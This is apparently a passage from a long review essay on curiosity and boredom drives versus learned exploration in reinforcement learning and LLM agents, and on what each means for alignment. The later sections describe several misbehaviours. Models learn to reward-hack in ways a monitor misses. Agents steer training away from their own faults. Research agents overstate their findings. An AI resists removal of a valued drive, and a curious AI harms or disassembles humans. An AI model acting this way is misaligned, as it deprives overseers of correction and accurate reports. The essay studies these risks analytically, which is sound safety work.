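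Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) cite several earlier studies that found this reversal in real models in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They then looked for it during training by giving the base model as many attempts at the training questions as the model being trained had made. The model being trained solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more of them.

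The model's answers also became less varied on questions it had never solved. GRPO gives no training signal when every attempt at a question is wrong, because no attempt scores above the average. The loss of variety on these questions therefore came from training on the ones the model had solved.

Song and colleagues tried to prevent this with the usual count bonus, 1/√N, where N is how often the model has given the same final answer to the same question. Counting is practical because the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a typical question. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve its test scores, perhaps because the model kept repeating answers it had already found to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus the first three times it appears and a penalty from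 the fifth time onward, which is a simple form of boredom. The program also drops the bonus when every answer in a group is correct, so it never pushes the model away from a question it has mastered.

A separate method, the repetition penalty, ignores history and penalises an answer for matching others in the same group of eight.

The count bonus encourages exploration during training, while the repetition penalty encourages varied output afterwards. A model could collect the count bonus by giving one rare answer eight times and then moving on to another, exploring widely but finishing with little variety. It could avoid the repetition penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers every time and never trying a ninth. In practice, eight attempts at an unsolved question produced 4.8 different answers with neither method, 4.9 with the count bonus and 5.4 with the repetition penalty.

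The table shows test scores at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Llama trained on easier problems and Qwen on harder ones.

| Training | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| With count bonus | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| With repetition penalty | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

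Both methods improved every score but restored only part of what training had removed. With correctness as its only reward, Llama's pass@32 peaked at 46.5%, then fell to 39.5%. With the repetition penalty, it ended at 42.6%, which makes up less than half of the drop. The tests stopped at 32 attempts, so they don't show whether either method would close the gap at 512.

The bonus was off during these tests, so the extra variety remained after the drive that produced it was gone. This fits the case for a temporary drive. But a high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right, and an agent working alone has to notice that its first answer failed and then try another.

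### When the first method fails

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could find another solution when their first one failed. The agents answered questions by calling functions from a library of 4,450, and every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. The program disabled the first relevant function the agent called and plainly told the agent to try a different one. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 41%, and GPT-4o's from 61% to 38%. Larger models scored higher overall but were no better at recovering.

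In more than half of the failures, the functions the agent needed never appeared in its search results. When the researchers supplied only the three relevant functions, one open model lost very little accuracy. Much of the weakness was therefore in looking for an alternative rather than using one. These models date from 2024, and the researchers tried models trained to reason at length only in preliminary experiments.

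Some agents don't look for an alternative. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made an identical call at least three times in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of its samples and another in 28.9%. The more repetitive model also reused a failed plan in 55.3% of samples, compared with 3.6% for the other, so this rigidity varies widely between models.

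Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that six small language models, with between 0.135 and 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to repeat a faulty call after it failed. The program that runs an agent normally adds each failed call and its error message to the model's input. The faulty call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% before the failure to 54% afterwards. Most of the increase came from having the text of the call in the input, regardless of the error message's content, because language models tend to copy recent text from their input.

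Gumaan then let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. Under the usual arrangement, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Three remedies had very different effects:

- Deleting the failed call from the input raised repeats to 80%. The model always chose its most likely output, so the same input led to the same mistake.
- Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls didn't clearly reduce repetition, although the model did complete more tasks.
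- Blocking the model from writing a call that had already failed cut repeats to 8%, and cut the share of runs that ended in a loop from 29% to 12%.

The block works like a very crude boredom. It pushes the model away from what it has already tried without directing it toward anything better, and it takes effect at once because it doesn't depend on further training. But the model completed only 42% of the tasks, exactly as before. Getting out of loops gave it more chances, but it was too weak to use them. Nearly a fifth of its actions were ordinary prose where the program required a call.

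A crude disturbance did improve success in a different experiment. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated puzzle box with interlocking parts and sometimes reported the opposite of what its last action had done. With accurate reports, the model opened the box in 23% of trials. With 40% of reports reversed, it opened the box in about 66% and repeated sequences of actions less often. Success fell again when more reports were reversed. There were only 30 trials at each level, and the link between less repetition and more success is a correlation. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that the model was handling accurate reports badly.

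Good control would be better than either remedy. On a physical version of the box, a simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded every time, while OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 80% of trials. Escaping a loop doesn't prove good control. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) restarted agents at points where they had already repeated a wrong action three or six times, and some changed course with no sign in their reasoning that they had noticed the repetition.

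Some experiments suggest that agents get better at finding another way when they explore broadly in training, or when they get a crude push to try something else once they are stuck. The evidence against learned control comes from small or older models that were not trained specifically to manage their own exploration. It shows that an otherwise capable model can lack this skill, but not that a built-in drive would work better than the skill in a model that had it.

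### Tasks that training never covered

If curiosity builds general knowledge of a world, it should help an agent with tasks set after it has explored. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in versions of the same agent. Each version first explored with no task. The researchers then kept its world model and recorded experience, threw away its policy, and trained a new policy for a task.

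The largest benefit came in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools. An agent that explored for 5 million steps and then practised for 500,000 scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice. Agent57's curiosity bonus was the best reward in this game.

For a single task, however, exploring first took more steps than it saved. The curious agent used 5.5 million steps in all, while an agent starting from nothing would have needed about 3.1 million to reach the same score. Each further task in the same world might save about 2.6 million steps, so exploring first would reduce the total from the second task onward if the others benefited equally. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) makes the same argument for its own method, whose pretraining is shared across all the tasks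 that follow.

Keller and colleagues also found that too much preparation can reduce flexibility. They trained some policies for longer inside the frozen world model before letting them practise in the real game. In Craftax, moderate amounts of this training raised the policy's initial score but made it worse at learning from practice. With the most training, the initial score stopped improving and later learning suffered badly. They suspect the policy became committed to the parts of the game that its world model already represented well. In a simulated walking task, however, more of this training helped throughout.

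Curiosity did better overall than rewards for visiting rare states or for having controllable effects, but no single reward was best in every environment. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) show in *From Curiosity to Competence* why the best choice depends on the environment. They built a grid with ordinary floor, lava that ends the episode, and ice on which the agent slips at random. Their first agent kept a table of what each action did in each position. When it was rewarded for information gain, it discovered the most but often slid off the ice into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. When it was rewarded for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had found the ice uncontrollable.

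The researchers' second agent learned its own world model from images, which changed what the rewards measured. The model's internal description of a place kept shifting as it trained, so an agent rewarded for novelty could go on collecting reward in familiar surroundings. The information-gain reward, which in theory ignores noise, fixed the agent's attention on walls that moved at random, because the researchers had to use an approximation that didn't distinguish what the agent had yet to learn from what was random.

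This agent then worked for extrinsic reward alone in grids it had never seen. Agents that had explored for novelty or information gain did best in predictable grids, while those that had explored for empowerment did better in random ones. Agents that combined information gain with empowerment generally did at least as well as those that used either alone. A designer who builds in one drive therefore has to guess what kind of world the agent will meet, and a combination reduces the risk of guessing wrong. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest that future agents should adjust the mixture to their surroundings, which would require learned control because a fixed drive can't do this.

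These results support exploring first and keeping what was learned, as Byrnes proposes. They don't show that the drive should then disappear, since neither study compared agents that kept it with agents that lost it during the new task. Both studies also had separate phases for exploring and working, whereas an agent that learns throughout its life gets no signal that its exploration phase is over. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that most research on exploration without rewards either separates these phases or resets the agent's memory between episodes.

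On present evidence, a built-in drive carries over to new environments more reliably than a learned exploration policy does. RL² took much longer in mazes larger than those it had trained on, and it did badly when the controls were reversed, a change that wouldn't affect a bonus for unvisited places. However, nobody has compared the two approaches after equal amounts of training.

### Useful work that is dull

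A drive rewards a kind of experience whether or not it is useful, so it can mislead an agent when what interests it isn't what is most useful to learn. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses this to explain why some students are bored by the mathematics of lightning. Human curiosity is far older than science, and evolution has not had time to make the most useful kinds of learning feel exciting. An agent that judged information by its expected usefulness could adjust much sooner. Liu and van der Schaar object to fixed learning mechanisms for a similar reason.

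An agent with a curiosity drive can still choose dull work, but only when the extrinsic reward makes up for the curiosity reward it gives up. Suppose a textbook takes 40 hours to read and brings a curiosity reward of 0.05 an hour, while a book of puzzles brings 0.2. If β is the weight on curiosity, choosing the textbook gives up 0.15β an hour, or 6β in total. With β at 1, the agent will choose the textbook only when the knowledge is worth more than 6 points of extrinsic reward, and with β at 0.1, only when it is worth more than 0.6. The agent gives up the same amount whether the knowledge is trivial or vital, and only a change in β can reduce that amount.

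The claim that learned control is better at dull work rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. None of these experiments compared an agent with a built-in drive to one with learned control on a long, monotonous job with its reward at the end. The closest evidence is that curiosity bonuses distracted agents from scoring in easy Atari games. This shows that a drive can compete with a task, but an easy game is little like a long, monotonous job.

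The argument also assumes that the agent judges its work correctly. Suppose a sound method succeeds on 10% of attempts and an unsound one never does. If an agent starts out 50% sure that a method is sound, ten failures will lower that to 26%, and it will sensibly start to look elsewhere. But if it starts out 99.9% sure, it will still be 98% sure after thirty failures. A crude rule to quit after ten failures would stop it from persisting with an unsound method, but would also make it abandon a sound one 35% of the time. The rule is most useful when the agent's confidence is misplaced, which is more likely in conditions unlike those in which it learned to judge its work.

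Language models have shown poor judgement about when to quit. Wang and colleagues gave agents some questions that they couldn't answer with the available functions. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying until it ran out of turns. Someone who saw only Qwen's persistence might mistake it for an ability to do tedious work well.

Boredom with monotony and boredom with failure would affect such work very differently. A drive against monotony would interrupt the courier's two hundred addresses even if every check had gone well. Gumaan's block would not interrupt her, because it applies only to calls that have already failed. A designer could let learned judgement run the agent and keep a limit like Gumaan's for when that judgement goes wrong. The limit would do little harm in dull work that is going well, but it could still cut short a task that succeeds only after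 many identical attempts.

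## What does each do to alignment with human values?

Byrnes's case for switching curiosity off was originally about alignment. In the discussion of the burning house, the other participant asked whether an AI without curiosity would think of every way to save him. Byrnes replied that this is a question about capabilities, because it assumes the AI is trying to save him. Byrnes was worried about an AI that cares about the person's welfare but is also curious about how people behave when they're on fire, and so feels torn about whether to step in.

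A weak curiosity drive is unlikely to decide matters of life and death, but it can decide many smaller ones. As an invented example, suppose the AI counts Byrnes's death as a loss of 100 and a minor annoyance as a loss of 0.1, while seeing a new human reaction earns a curiosity reward of 1, weighted by β. With β at 0.5, the AI pulls him out of the fire. But it also hides his keys to see what he does, because the loss is 0.1 and the weighted reward is 0.5. It leaves his keys alone only once β is below 0.1.

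Anything else an AI wanted for its own sake could compete with its concern for people in the same way. Curiosity deserves special attention because developers have a reason to build it in. Byrnes thinks the drive is probably essential in early training. He would like the finished AI to keep brainstorming, pondering and looking things up, but only because it expects this to help people.

### Exploring where mistakes are permanent

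Curiosity can also do harm when no other motive conflicts with it, because an agent can learn what some actions do only by taking them, and some actions are irreversible. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

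An agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any environment that follows computable rules, including rules with an element of chance, its expected future reward approaches over time the best possible from its current situation. This standard is lenient, since an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as any agent could there.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever. They then prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that the agent runs out of recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", a word they chose because an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ordinary ability to act.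 But the theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, which could include a bystander's death.

The proof can be illustrated with an agent that has pulled a lever 99 times and will never pull it again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some possible world is exactly like the real one except that the 100th pull brings the highest reward forever. Nothing the agent observes can rule that world out, and the guarantee of optimality covers it too, so the agent has to pull the lever again. The same reasoning then applies to the 101st pull, and the agent keeps trying every recognisable course of action forever. If one of them has even a one-in-a-million chance of killing the agent each time, the agent will eventually die.

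One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never be sure.

Exploring less and less doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its chance of exploring falls toward zero as its uncertainty shrinks, yet the theorem still applies. To see how this can happen, consider a simpler agent that explores at step t with a chance of 1/t, where each exploration has a 1% chance of destroying it. The expected number of explorations grows without limit, so the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, although it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps. If the chance of exploring is 1/t² instead, the agent explores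 fewer than two times on average in its lifetime and has a 98% chance of surviving forever, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. For a proposal like Byrnes's, how quickly exploration fades therefore matters as well as the level it reaches.

An agent that explores only when it expects to gain from it can stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the moment never comes. At the start, there is a one-in-four chance that the second action already gives 1, and trying it is worth about 0.59 on a scale where always taking the first is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will never give 1 rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent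 returns to the first action and never tries the second again.

This agent may miss a button that starts working later, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. By the same reasoning, it can refuse to try something when the likely benefits don't justify the danger. This is a reason to favour exploration as a means over exploration for its own sake. However, the agent's caution depends on how accurate its beliefs about danger are and how much weight it gives to anyone who might get hurt.

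The theorem rules out an agent that is both certain to learn the best behaviour in any world through its own experiments and safe in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It can't predict what a particular curious robot will do, because no trained system has a guarantee covering every computable environment and the theorem gives no timescale.

### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

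Elon Musk has proposed that curiosity could make an AI safe. In July 2023, he said the AI built by his new company, xAI, should be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality, which raises the question of whose morality to program. He also worried that an AI with a built-in idea of good could easily flip to the opposite. Scott Alexander quotes and answers these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

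The proposal is attractive, and Alexander writes of his "deep affection" for it. It doesn't require anyone to draw up a moral code for the whole world. People are much harder to predict than rocks, and an AI that destroyed them would lose information it could never recover. An AI rewarded for learning progress would have a reason to preserve whatever it didn't yet understand, and people may well be the most complicated things within its reach.

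That reason lasts only until the AI has learned what it can. An agent driven by learning progress loses interest in what it has mastered, for the same reason that it stops watching a noisy television. A count bonus fades too. If an AI treats each person as another example of the same thing, it gets a bonus of 1 for studying the first human and about 0.00001 for the eight-billionth. Alexander points to scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

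Being interesting doesn't protect anyone's welfare, even while the interest lasts. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. *God Mode is Boring* also distinguishes interest from welfare, but from the standpoint of human readers. It compares a comfortable, dull world called the Pod with Galactic Westeros, where some lives are wonderful and others are terrible. It claims that most people would rather Galactic Westeros existed, even if they wouldn't choose to live there. An AI that wanted an interesting universe would judge humanity from outside, much as a reader judges a novel.

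Soares argues that even if an AI is curious about people, keeping them around is not the most efficient way to satisfy its curiosity. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI could build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds wouldn't be human. Alexander imagines an AI that scans everyone, runs simulations that use few resources, and takes the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. To survive on Musk's argument, people would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make from the same matter and energy, which is much harder than being more interesting than Mars.

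Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make a maximally curious AI. Rewarding an AI whenever it acts curious might instil some other concept that fits the same behaviour. During training, the AI might explore lost cities in Guatemala, send probes to Neptune's moons and pass every test of curiosity, when what it wants is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It might later decide that an empty solar system is easiest to know completely. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

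The experiments on artificial curiosity support a related worry. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that people would find very boring but that scores extremely well. His example is random noise, as in the noisy television problem. The agent that stepped back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge was correctly following a faulty bonus. In Alexander's example of an AI whose goal is an empty solar system, the designers rewarded the right behaviour, but the AI learned the wrong concept from it. A better formula for curiosity might fix a faulty bonus, but it wouldn't stop an AI from learning the wrong concept.

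Alexander acknowledges that the second fault affects any goal developers try to instil by reward, but he thinks several features of Musk's plan make it harder to overcome. Office work gives developers far more practice at getting AI to follow orders than at getting it to be curious in the right way. Developers could tell an obedient AI slightly smarter than people to work on alignment, while a curious one might prefer to study insects. Alexander also speculates that the concepts closest to good curiosity are unusually bad ones to instil by mistake, since an AI that learned one might want to vivisect people. Finally, developers can order an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop, but they can't count on a curious AI to obey. A trained curiosity could also flip, as Musk fears a trained morality might, leaving an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to interesting people.

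Alexander doesn't object to an AI that wants to understand the universe, as long as this isn't the whole plan for making it safe. So his criticism allows a little curiosity alongside a strong concern for people, which brings back the problem of Byrnes's burning house.

### An AI that never gets bored

Removing the drive could be a loss too, if the drive is part of what makes a future good. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, in the top three qualities whose loss would strip the future of most of its value. In *Value Is Fragile*, he argues more generally that human value has several dimensions, and that losing just one could leave the future worthless. One example is a future without boredom, in which people replay a single perfect experience for eternity.

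Yudkowsky thinks novelty belongs in the particular games, problems and conversations that make up a life, not in low-level processes such as breathing or high-level ones such as thinking. For example, a scientist would be making a mistake if she got bored with changing her mind in response to evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum. He roughly defines something as novel if it has a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover, which is close to what a learning-progress bonus rewards.

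Despite this similarity, an agent that explores well might not share the human taste for variety. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and can't calculate in advance which recipe is best. With a billion galaxies available, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one forever.

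The cheesecake eater explores superbly, but only as a means to its goal. It would know that a human would find its life boring, and it wouldn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real superintelligence to want anything so simple, but the example shows that an AI could explore well without valuing variety for its own sake, though the two usually go together in people. Such an AI would have varied experiences only for as long as they helped it reach its goal.

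Critics of Yudkowsky have argued that boredom is a sound strategy rather than a human quirk. Animals and coastguards both use search patterns that break off from one area and jump to another, because this is an efficient way to find scattered targets. That is a good reason to expect an AI to behave as if bored while it is still searching, but not once the search is over. The critics would be right if useful discoveries never ran out, and nobody knows how close the real world comes to that.

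Some commenters under *In Praise of Boredom* doubted that people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. They said many people are happy to win in the same way year after year, or to play Mario Kart thousands of times. One commenter replied that even these lives change more from year to year than they seem to, and would be unbearable if they were as repetitive as a video game. Another pointed out that interest can recover, so someone who eats strawberries every six months may enjoy them nearly as much as ever. These objections affect how much variety a good future needs, and for whom, more than whether it needs any.

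Whether an AI gets bored is separate from whether it cares about variety in people's lives. A cook may be content to eat porridge every day and still change the menu for his guests because he knows they like variety. Another cook might serve porridge every day because it got the best ratings in the first week. Only the second cook's guests lose something, so an AI like the first cook would fit Taylor's view that replacing innate curiosity isn't obviously a big problem for human values. The lack of variety in the AI's own experiences would affect the value of the future only if those experiences were part of what gives the future value. That could become important if AI systems have experiences and greatly outnumber people.

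Giving the second cook a boredom drive wouldn't help the guests much. He would want variety in his own work, so he might change the menu or leave the kitchen. An essay in Scientific American argues that smarter and more autonomous machines are likely to have something like boredom, and that the way people respond to boredom is a reason to worry about what such machines would do. A bored AI might neglect dull but vital work, such as checking medicines, or push new things on people who would rather keep playing Mario Kart.

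An AI that doesn't value variety might also remove people's boredom instead of its causes. *Against Against Boredom* contains the objection that eliminating boredom serves people's feelings at the expense of their well-being. The same discussion points out that nobody needs to edit boredom out of people in a world with plenty of interesting things to do. But an AI whose only goal was to stop people from feeling bored could achieve it either by giving them interesting things to do or by editing their brains, and editing their brains might be easier.

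People therefore need an AI to care about variety in their lives, and neither a boredom drive nor skill at exploring makes it care. Byrnes's proposal doesn't either, though it is compatible with such concern.

### Overseeing an agent that directs its own learning

Learned control avoids the conflict in the burning house, at least by design. If an agent explores only because exploring helps it reach its goals, it has no second goal to conflict with the first. In practice, exploration may not stay purely instrumental. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to pursue some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

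Learned control also makes an agent better at pursuing bad goals. A system trained to keep people on a website would benefit from learning which visitors are lonely and what keeps them from logging off. A curious system with the same goal might waste much of its time on trivia, but one with excellent learned control would investigate only what was useful for that goal. If Byrnes is right that learned control works better than the drive, replacing the drive removes an inefficiency that might have limited the damage.

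A built-in drive is easier to inspect than learned control. A curiosity bonus is a short piece of code, so designers can read it, record what triggers it and turn it off by setting β to zero. They still have to find out what the agent learned from it. Learned control may have no comparable part to inspect. An RL² agent's way of exploring is spread through the weights of its network, along with everything else it has learned. Other systems fall in between. Agent57's controller picks from 32 settings, and designers can log its choices. MAGELLAN produces a readable estimate of what the agent can do.

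Self-directed exploration can also weaken the training that is supposed to correct an agent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. If a model takes a certain approach once in a million attempts, and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the approach never comes up, in which case training can't directly reward or penalise it. An agent that chooses what to try therefore influences how training changes it. It could steer training away from its own faults by accident, by preferring tasks it already handles in its usual way, or on purpose, if it understood its training.

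Developers might respond by adding a monitor that penalises suspicious exploration. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Monitors make errors, and a model that loses reward only when the monitor catches it can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may stop working later. The same could happen to a monitor for exploration. The agent's own account of what it tried isn't a safe substitute, because the research agents in Epoch AI's experiment overstated their findings.

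Cohen and colleagues' answer is an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Mentee sometimes hands control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn from what the mentor does. Otherwise, it takes whichever action looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, provided there is a limit on how far ahead Mentee looks. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

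Mentee explores only as safely as its mentor does. A surgeon, for example, would be no use as the mentor for an agent that flies planes. If a mentor could recognise every dangerous action in advance, it would be better to let the agent act and have the mentor veto the dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible, since a mentor may avoid some dangerous plans only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes one.

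The probability that Mentee hands control to a human also falls gradually to zero, so human involvement in its exploration fades much as the drive does in Byrnes's proposal. In both cases, the fading is safe only if the agent has learned the right things by then. Mentee decides when to ask based on its own estimate of what it still has to learn.

### What remains when the reward stops

Once β reaches zero, the agent may keep exploring out of habit. It may have learned to want novelty for its own sake, in which case it will also look for new ways to get it. Or it may have learned to want whatever earns reward, in which case it will stop exploring as soon as it realizes that exploration no longer earns reward.

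A simple calculation shows how a habit might survive. An agent can take a direct route or a detour through unfamiliar rooms. A standard training method adjusts a single number that sets how often it takes the detour. Once the bonus ends, the pressure against the detour is proportional to

p(1 − p) · c

where p is the share of trips on which the agent takes the detour and c is the extrinsic reward that the detour costs. If the detour costs nothing, this pressure is zero and the habit stays. If it does cost something, reducing the habit from 99% of trips to 50% takes about eight times as much training as reducing it from 90% to 50%. At 99%, the agent takes the direct route so seldom that it rarely finds out that the route is better. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a similarly simplified model to study how a model's initial traits affect later reinforcement learning,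 and describes one of the effects as "rich-get-richer".

Real habits don't always follow this calculation. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, training for correct proofs alone nearly stopped the model from consulting its textbook, although the reward didn't penalize reading. The model had learned that habit in earlier training, not from a bonus for reading in the experiment. The result still suggests that information-seeking can disappear quickly when nothing rewards it. This might make the drive easier to remove, but its useful habits might disappear too.

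Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training set-ups. However, a trait's spread under reward doesn't show how long the trait will last without that reward.

More direct evidence that early influences can persist comes from language models, though it doesn't involve curiosity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about AI behaviour to the text on which models first train. Documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while documents about misbehaving AI made misalignment more common. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. However, the models acquired these tendencies by learning to predict text, and a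 tendency learned from a reward might be easier or harder to remove.

Developers can try to remove an unwanted trait from a model by deleting the training examples that display it, but this often works surprisingly badly. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied this problem in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. For two traits, confusion about dates and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, they traced most of the failure to the teacher. In some cases, dropping a small set of prompts left the trait in place, but keeping those prompts and having a different teacher answer them removed it. If a developer trained a curious model's successor on its answers, the successor might inherit the curiosity even after the developer had deleted every answer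 that looked curious.

Evidence is also mixed on whether training teaches models to want reward itself. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and some other authority wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. If a model did want reward, cutting β to zero would stop it from exploring for novelty once it learned of the change. The developer would have removed the curiosity but would still have an AI that cares about its grader, which could be a worse problem.

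A value may be harder to remove than a habit because the agent can resist losing it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that still cares about code that uses memory elegantly, long after the goal this instinct served is gone. They also imagine an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes and turns down an offer to become happy, because its happier future self would make fewer cubes. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have the same reason to resist losing its curiosity. Byrnes proposes turning the curiosity drive off once the AI is intelligent enough, and aware enough of its own thinking, to manage without it, but by then it may also be able to foresee the change and work against it. Turning the drive off earlier would be safer in this respect, but the AI might not yet have learned to explore without it.

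Developers could try to confine the drive's effects to one part of the model from the start of training. GRAFT, a method by Hu and colleagues, does this for reward hacking. When a monitor detects a hack during training, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to designated parameters, which the researchers delete at the end. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned the intended task, but they tested only small models and simple monitors. Applied to curiosity, the method would confine everything learned from the bonus to parameters that developers could later remove. Developers want to discard everything a model learns from reward hacks, but with curiosity they would want to remove only the appetite for novelty and keep the knowledge and skill that came with it. Both might be stored in the same parameters.
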